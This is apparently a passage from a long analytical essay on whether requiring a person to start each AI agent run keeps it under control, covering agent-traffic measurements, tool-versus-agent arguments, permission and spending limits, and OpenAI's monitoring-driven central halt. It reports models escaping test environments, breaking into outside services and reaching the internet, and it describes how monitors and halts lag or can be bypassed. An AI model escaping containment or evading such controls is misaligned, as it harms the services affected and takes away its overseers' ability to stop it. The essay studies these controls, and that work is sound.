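Li had no accounts whose operation was already known, so the main test of the method was a natural experiment. A security breach forced Moltbook offline on January 31. When it reopened on February 3, owners had to log their agents in again. Li puts the shutdown at 44 hours, although the paper's times imply about 68. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, which Li took as evidence that people were running them.

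The experiment gives only modest support. Li compares the 87.7% with an overall rate of 36.9%, but the study's own overall rate is 54.8%. Li also claims elsewhere that the regular agents returned before people did because they needed no manual reconfiguration. If every agent needed its owner to log it in, its return time shows how soon the owner noticed the problem, which may have little to do with what normally starts its posts.

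Lewis accepts that strict regularity is good evidence of automation, but objects that irregular timing doesn't prove a person started the activity. An agent may start off schedule because another account mentioned it, because the site limited its requests and it had to try again, or because its owner's laptop was shut. It may also start on schedule but not post.

Skipped heartbeats and outages can both change how an agent is classified. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p) in the long run. An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats scores 0.71, which is ambiguous under Li's method, and it would have to post at more than 75% of them to count as regular. An outage has a larger effect. An agent with 24 gaps of exactly four hours and one gap of 48 hours scores about 1.5, so it would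 be classified as human-influenced. The shutdown may have had this effect on accounts that posted both before and after it, since Li describes removing only gaps under a second.

Very fast posting is better evidence of automation than a regular rhythm. One agent that Lewis studied posted two comments, each over 700 characters long, less than a thousandth of a second apart, which nobody could do by typing. This shows that software sent the comments, but a person could have started the run a minute earlier by typing "reply to everything in your feed".

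Regular posting may also follow a schedule that a person set. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) used timed jobs to start each of its Moltbook agents about 400 times in a week, or once every 25 minutes. If the agents posted each time, they would look autonomous by Li's measure, but the researchers had chosen the schedule and written the instruction for every session. Li's "autonomous" accounts are therefore at most machine-initiated, and their timing can't show whether an agent or its owner chose the interval.

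A few operators may also account for much of the activity. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected in the initial period, nearly all on one day, and attributed them to a single person's scripts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) used later data, from April and May 2026, and found that the busiest tenth of accounts wrote 78% of posts. The busiest account posted once every 3.4 minutes for 15 days. Estimates of how much activity people start on the same site could therefore differ greatly depending on whether they count accounts or posts. Cha and Kim also could not verify that all the accounts were automated.

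### What websites can see

Figures for web traffic vary even more, mainly because they cover different kinds of visit. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) reports that AI agents browsing on a person's behalf made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors in 30 days, while other automated visitors made up 44%. Packer's service detects only visitors that run JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive. Cloudflare counts every request for a page, including those from programs that don't run JavaScript, and puts the automated share above 60%.

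*AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports a figure from the data company 51Degrees that is 65 times Packer's 0.2%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because 51Degrees counts AI bots in general, including those that harvest pages, whereas Packer counts only assistants that use a real browser for someone. Packer's data also come from a few dozen customers, who probably signed up because they were worried about bots.

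Traffic from agents is growing from this low base. The security company DataDome measured a 41.5% increase in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). In another security company's data for October, Meta and OpenAI together sent 89% of agents' requests, and Meta's Muse alone sent 59% (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*).

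None of these figures separates visits started by people from visits started by machines. When Muse opens a page about headphones, its user may have just asked for a recommendation, or may have asked three weeks ago to hear about any price below $100. The shop's server receives a similar request in both cases.

### A log that would settle the question

To measure how much activity people start, a company would need one entry for each run. For the invoice assistant, part of a day's log might look like this:

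| Run | Immediate trigger | Who chose the time | Authority | Approval during the run | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk's typed request | The clerk | The clerk's request | None | 5 |
| 2 | A clock at 7:00 | The owner | The owner's standing instruction | The owner, at 9:00 | 20 |
| 3 | An email from a supplier | The supplier | The owner's standing instruction | None | 8 |
| 4 | A timer set during run 2 | The assistant | The owner's standing instruction | None | 7 |

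A person started one of the four runs and 5 of the 40 tool calls (12.5%). People took part in two of the runs, if typing the request counts. One run started itself, and a person had authorized all four. Recording approval in a separate column helps prevent readers from confusing involvement with initiation, as happens with the 73% figure. Each subagent needs its own entry with the number of the run that started it, so that readers can count either whole jobs or individual runs.

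Companies already collect some data on what starts AI runs. GitHub records a trigger for almost every Copilot session, and the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied records triggers and the links between tasks. The larger gap is in programs that customers build on a company's models. Their harnesses would have to send a run number and trigger type with each call, which would let the model provider count runs without reading anyone's messages. Some developers would label their runs wrongly, so the provider would also need to check a sample of labels against customers' records.

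## Does requiring a person to start each run keep a system under control?

A firm that is uneasy about its invoice assistant could delete the schedule, the mailbox trigger and the timer, and leave only a Start button for the clerk. Every entry in the log would then begin with a person. The argument that this keeps the assistant under control has five premises:

1. Without a call, nothing computes.
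2. A person makes every call.
3. The person can judge whether to make it.
4. Little can go wrong within one run.
5. Ceasing to call is a safe way to stop.

All five premises are roughly true of a translation program that takes in one text and returns another. The user knows what they asked for, the program can't affect anything else, and a user who dislikes the results can close the window. They become harder to defend as a system takes on longer and more useful work.

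### What waiting guarantees

The premise that nothing computes without a call is the most secure of the five. A language model can't spend the night working on a plan if nothing calls it. But its earlier outputs can keep having effects. Suppose the clerk asks for help with the rent, the assistant writes a script that pays the landlord $3,000 on the first of every month, and the harness installs it. The script will keep paying the firm's rent even if nobody calls the model again, perhaps after the firm has moved out.

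The premise that a person makes every call is false for nearly all agents, because the harness makes every call after the first. The firm could make it true by having the clerk click before each call, but paying one invoice would then take three clicks, and a run of 50 calls would take 50. Few firms would accept that, so in practice the rule is only that a person starts each run. The clerk's control over the rest of the run then depends on how well the clerk can judge the request beforehand and how much harm the run can do.

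### Can the person judge the request?

When the clerk presses Start, the screen shows the clerk's request but not what the assistant will do. The clerk may not need to foresee the steps, as long as they know how similar runs have gone and check the result before relying on it.

Some results are much easier to check than to find. Suppose a customer pays $61,317.42 in one transfer without listing the invoices it covers, and 40 invoices are open. There are about 1.1 trillion possible combinations, but once the assistant proposes one, the clerk can add it up in a minute. Gwern notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that Bostrom made a similar point about AI systems that only answer questions. People can check some answers with little effort, and can put more effort into checking a random sample of the others. Sampling works well against frequent errors but poorly against rare ones. If 20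 payments are wrong and the clerk checks a random 10% of all payments, the chance of missing every error is about 12%. If only one is wrong, the chance of missing it is 90%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, argued that the most valuable answers would often be the hardest to check. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, was answering Karnofsky's essay. He pointed out that if a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. If an AI system proposes a DNA sequence that will produce a protein to cure cancer, people may be unable to work out for themselves whether the protein will fold as predicted. After a dozen such answers, the user either takes them on faith or gives up most of the benefit. (A laboratory can test a protein before any patient receives it, so the problem is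 worse for advice that nobody can try out first.)

Requiring answers to be understandable doesn't solve this, because a system that selects its explanations for their effect on the reader can do harm through the explanation itself. Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that the patient will almost certainly die soon. Although the system only answers a question that a person chose to ask, its answer leads the patient to despair and commit suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true.

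A contributor to *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a forum discussion, replied that the example describes an agent. They argued that a tool would choose its answer separately from how to present it, so it wouldn't select the wording for its effect on the patient. This answers the example well, but safety then depends on the system's design rather than on the person's request. The contributor admitted that the more specific the definition became, the less confident they were that powerful AI would be built to fit it.

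Bengio's Scientist AI can be seen as an attempt to design that separation. It returns only a probability, which leaves little room to choose words for their effect. Bengio and colleagues also proposed using such a system as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high. If the estimates are good, that could make up for a person's poor judgment. But software would call the Scientist AI before each action, so the protection would no longer come from requiring a person to start each run.

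Yudkowsky didn't dismiss human approval, but he thought anyone choosing a design that relies on it should understand exactly what passing a plan through a person achieves. He wrote that he hadn't made much progress on describing this precisely.

### What can happen before the run ends?

Drexler's bounded services provide the best defense of the premise that little can go wrong within one run. If a translation service has ten seconds of computing time, no network connection and no memory of earlier texts, little can go wrong beyond a bad translation. Drexler doesn't claim that this settles the matter for all AI. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that he did not intend "to disregard agent-focused concerns".

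Agents can take a much wider range of actions, and a run can last for hours. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested left their controlled environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. People had decided to run the test, but that decision could not protect the services because the harm came from what the models did afterward.

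A single answer can also lead a person to drop the requirement. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan will use the person's resources as effectively as possible. One of the most effective resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The clerk might ask, "How can we stop missing discounts?" and the assistant might recommend that a timer start it every ten minutes to check the mailbox. That advice would be sensible and honest, but if the clerk followed it, a person would no longer need to start each run.

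A person's start does limit one thing, which is the number of runs. Suppose the harness lets the assistant spend at most $2,000 per run. The largest possible loss in a day is

number of runs × limit per run

If each run can lose at most $2,000, a clerk who starts 20 runs a day can lose the firm at most $40,000 a day. If every incoming email starts a run, a supplier whose faulty software sends 2,000 emails could cost the firm up to $4 million. The clerk's slowness therefore protects the firm even if the clerk judges every request badly. But a total spending limit of $40,000 a day would give the same protection, however the runs were started.

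### Does ceasing to call stop anything?

Requiring a person to start each run lets people stop using the system by not starting it again, but it doesn't give them a way to stop a run already in progress. If a clerk decides not to press Start tomorrow, today's run will still continue until it finishes unless the clerk has a way to interrupt it.

Interrupting office software is usually safe, unlike cutting the power to a walking robot. The clerk can stop a run after 12 of the 50 invoices and pay the other 38 by hand, as long as the harness doesn't stop between making a payment and recording it.

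A firm can stop an assistant that pays its suppliers by not starting the next run, but this assumes somebody still knows how to pay them by hand. After two years of automatic payments, the clerk who knew the bank's website may have left, and stopping the assistant would mean late fees and angry suppliers. The firm has become less willing to stop the assistant, even though the assistant hasn't resisted. Requiring a person to start each run is therefore most reliable as a control when a system is new, and a firm that wants to keep it reliable has to practice working without the assistant from time to time.

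### Competition and the person in the loop

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, predicted that people would give up tool AI even if it was safer. The main economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that says speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts take up more of the total time.

Suppose an invoice takes three minutes of computing and one minute of the clerk's attention. Removing the clerk would save 25% of the time. If the software becomes ten times as fast, computing takes 0.3 minutes and the clerk still takes one, so removing the clerk would save 77%. Faster software therefore gives the firm a stronger reason to remove the clerk.

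Gwern adds that as people come to trust a system, they check it less and lose the skills they need to check it. In chess contests between teams that combined people and computers, people at first chose most of the moves, but later they only picked among the computer's suggestions. Gwern says that by about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Yudkowsky had likewise observed in 2012 that most software acts without asking permission, as when a computer divides up its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture.

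Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to read, test and compute will learn more from the same effort. An agent can always match a tool by only answering, as long as it has learned when to do that. This argument is about performance, so it doesn't show that the agent is safe. It also doesn't show that an agent has to start itself, because a coding agent that a developer starts can choose its own tests and sources as freely as one that a clock starts.

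An organization that cared only about speed would have more reason to remove approvals than human starts. If one click starts a run that handles 50 invoices, spending a minute on the click adds one minute to the whole run, while spending a minute approving each payment adds 50. But human starts cause long delays when nobody is there to start the run. An invoice that arrives at 6:00 p.m. on Friday waits 63 hours for a clerk who comes in at 9:00 a.m. on Monday.

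In 2023, commenters on *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* disagreed about how accurate the prediction had been. One thought Gwern was winning, because developers were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because single systems had turned out more general than supporters of tool AI expected but were still "extremely non-agentic".

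That description of the systems is out of date. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025. Its users typed each request, and it was supposed to ask before any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email. Futurism complained that this undercut the point of having an agent. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, usually worked for 5 to 30 minutes on one request, according to OpenAI's help page. A later version of that page, *ChatGPT agent*, directs people to another product for longer tasks. By 2026, companies could set up shared agents in ChatGPT that start on a schedule or when another program sends a request, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. Its suggested uses include processing purchase requests and contacting potential customers.

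People have given up many of the starts, as Gwern would expect, but they have kept more of the approvals than they would if only speed mattered. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that actions that change something require human approval by default, although whoever builds the agent can adjust this. Gwern allowed that regulation and fear of disasters might slow the change. A person also knows far more when approving an action than when starting a run, because by then the payee and the amount are known. People are giving up approvals for minor, reversible steps too, as when experienced users of Claude Code let it work without asking.

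The prediction has not come true everywhere. Most recorded sessions of GitHub's Copilot agent still appear to have begun with a person's action. Competition doesn't fully explain the change, either. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion website to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its developers want a docile tool. It also argues that companies are building agents on purpose because customers want them. Schedules and event triggers are evidence only for the second claim, since engineers added them with ordinary code.

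### Functions that need a real click

Web browsers already require a person to start some actions. They let a page open a new window or fill the whole screen only right after the user has clicked, tapped or pressed a key. A page that could do these things at any moment would be a nuisance, and a scammer could use one to steal passwords by filling the screen with a fake bank website.

The HTML standard calls this *transient activation*. The browser records the time of a click, and the page may use the restricted functions for the next few seconds (about five in Chrome). Opening a window uses up the activation, so one click can't open 20 windows. A looser form lasts from the user's first click until they leave the page, and covers less disruptive functions such as vibrating the phone. A page can't get around these limits by running code that "clicks" its own button, because the browser records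 whether it or a script on the page produced each click, and scripted clicks don't count.

The weakness is that any click counts, because the browser can detect a click but not what the person meant by it. Someone who clicks a photo to enlarge it also allows the page to open an advertisement within the next few seconds.

Franziska Roesner and colleagues (2012) addressed this in *User-Driven Access Control*, a design for operating systems. They wanted a person's ordinary actions to grant permission, without a separate question such as "Allow this app to use the camera?" Their solution was a special button that an app can display but the operating system controls:

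1. The app reserves a space on the screen for, say, a camera button.
2. The operating system draws the button there and makes sure the app can't disguise or cover it.
3. The user presses the button, and the operating system confirms that the press came from the user's own input and not from the app.
4. The operating system lets the app use the camera for that photo or that session.

The app never gets general permission to use the camera. The button has one fixed meaning, so pressing it, unlike clicking an arbitrary part of a web page, is good evidence of what the user wanted.

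Both designs rely on clicks coming from people. An AI agent usually controls a browser from outside the page, often through an interface built for automated testing. The browser treats clicks sent this way as real, so they grant the same few seconds of permission. Roesner and colleagues' buttons would have the same problem if the operating system let an agent move the pointer. A dot's cloud computer has no physical mouse, so software generates every click.

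When an agent operates the browser, the click requirement still protects it from a web page, which can't open windows until something outside the page clicks, but a click no longer shows that a person agreed. An operating system could restore some of that evidence by labeling each click with its source and refusing an agent's clicks on certain buttons. The firm could also move the decision to a device the agent can't reach, such as a security key that does nothing until someone touches it. For many online payments, European rules also require the bank to show the customer the amount and payee, and to make the approval code valid only for that amount and payee. If the agent prepared a payment of $1,840 and the owner approved it by fingerprint in the bank's app, the agent couldn't use that approval to send $18,400.

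### Permissions, limits and approvals

A firm that wants its assistant to work at night has to give up the human start, but can replace it with other controls.

| Control | What a person does | What it limits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human start | Clicks or types once per run | The number of runs | Harm within a run |
| Expiring permission | Renews it from time to time | How long an outdated instruction lasts | Harm before the next renewal |
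| Spending and step limits | Sets the numbers beforehand | The size of a loss | Harm that takes little money or few steps |
| Approval for consequential actions | Answers when the harness asks | Particular actions | Actions that nobody thought consequential |
| Central halting | Orders a stop, or lets software order it | How long known trouble lasts | Harm before anyone notices |

Unlike an ordinary standing instruction, a permission with an expiry date ends even if the owner forgets about it. If a forgotten permission lasts T days and the owner's wishes change at a random time during that period, the assistant acts against them for T/2 days on average, just as an invoice that arrives at a random time waits, on average, half the interval between scheduled checks.

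The best length depends on what a mistake costs. Let c be the cost of each renewal in the owner's time, λ the chance per day that the owner's wishes change, and h the harm done by each day of unwanted work. If changes are rare, the average daily cost is

c / T + λ × h × T / 2

which is lowest when

T = √(2c / (λh))

Suppose each renewal costs $2 of the owner's time and the owner's wishes change about once in 250 days, so λ is 0.004. Permission should then last 10 days if unwanted work does $10 of harm a day, and one day if it does $1,000, so 100 times the harm requires renewals only 10 times as often. The formula assumes that the owner thinks about each renewal rather than clicking out of habit.

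Spending and step limits work without anyone watching the assistant. OpenAI's security overview describes how a company can restrict the values that an agent may put in a request, so a payment tool could reject any amount above $2,000. The company would also need a second limit, such as one on total spending, because an agent could pay $10,000 in five parts. MangoApps' *Personal Agent FAQ*, a help page for workplace software, describes a daily cap on an agent's changes that resets at each user's midnight. With a cap of 50, an agent could make 50 changes just before midnight and 50 just after. A cap over any 24-hour period would prevent this. MangoApps doesn't cap reading, and in its settings a cap of 0 means no limit, which an administrator might easily mistake for allowing no changes.

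Money and steps are also poor measures of some kinds of harm. Sending the firm's customer list to a competitor takes one email and costs nothing. Firms therefore need to require approval for serious actions, whatever they cost. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes several settings, including one where ChatGPT asks before it reads an app's information or changes anything, and another where it can read without asking. If 3 of the 50 actions in a run are consequential, asking only about those leaves the clerk with 3 decisions, few enough that the clerk might think about each one.

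An approval is useful only if the screen gives the person the information needed to judge the action. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that a system's summary may leave out a serious drawback or present the plan too favorably. For example, if a fraudulent email led the assistant to replace a supplier's bank account number, "Pay Northside Paper $1,840" would still look normal. The harness can reduce this risk by building the approval screen from the payment order itself and using ordinary code to highlight that the account number is new. The model then chooses the payment but doesn't control how it appears to the clerk, which is the separation the forum contributor wanted in a tool.

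Such permissions are difficult to set partly because people have little experience with them. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes the philosopher Amanda Askell, who had looked into hiring a personal assistant. She found few arrangements between giving someone full power to act on your behalf, which would let them defraud you, and giving them too little power to do anything useful.

### Stopping by refusing calls

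All of these controls depend on people having chosen the right limits beforehand. A central halt is for cases where they didn't. OpenAI built one for its research after the July break-in, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, reports that it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind this, which tracks every research job that uses a model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a halt works:

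1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in the job.
2. If it finds a serious problem, it can pause the job without waiting for a person, by sending the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. When the job next requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

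The halt works because the model computes only when something calls it. This is also the best-supported premise in the argument for requiring a person to start each run, but Control Room uses it to stop runs instead. A person doesn't have to make each call by hand, as long as someone can refuse calls.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions so that the system doesn't have to check each request from scratch. OpenAI is working to make the halt immediate. An agent that takes 10 actions a minute would take about 6 in 35 seconds, and 1,000 such agents would take about 5,800. Whether that matters depends on the actions, since six file searches are harmless but six payments of $2,000 are not.

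Noticing a problem and deciding what to do can take far longer than stopping the system. On September 20, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent in training reached a chatbot on the public internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and that a staff member acknowledged it 3 minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. An agent taking 10 actions a minute would take about 120 actions before the alert and about 1,500 between the alert and the stop.

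Stopping worrying activity can take time even when everything works. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

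| Stage | Time allowed | Actions by one agent | Actions by 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring issues an alert | 30 minutes | 300 | 300,000 |
| Staff decide | 30 minutes | 300 | 300,000 |
| Model output stops | 35 seconds | 6 | 5,800 |

An instantaneous halt would prevent 6 of the roughly 606 actions, or about 1%. Letting the monitoring model pause the job itself would prevent up to 300, but more false alarms would then interrupt useful work. OpenAI has accepted that tradeoff for at least one kind of event. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet anyway.

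Control Room also stops the jobs if it breaks down or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, and the software refuses all the requests it covers until it is working again. Like a dead-man's switch, it lets the jobs continue only while something keeps confirming that they may. This is a reasonable choice for research, where an outage wastes time and money. A hospital that relied on an AI system to watch patients overnight would have to weigh the danger of a sudden stop against the danger of being unable to stop the system.

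Refusing new calls doesn't stop what earlier calls started. The script that pays the rent would keep running, so a firm that halts its assistant also has to look for scripts, timers and pending payments the assistant left behind. A central halt also stops only the calls that pass through the center. US lawmakers have proposed letting the government order dangerous AI systems to slow down or stop, but Stan reports that experts doubt an off switch would be enough. Large models run in many data centers, which engineers design to keep working when one part fails, and the company that made a model may not control all of them. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can answer calls to it on their own computers, where nobody else can refuse them.
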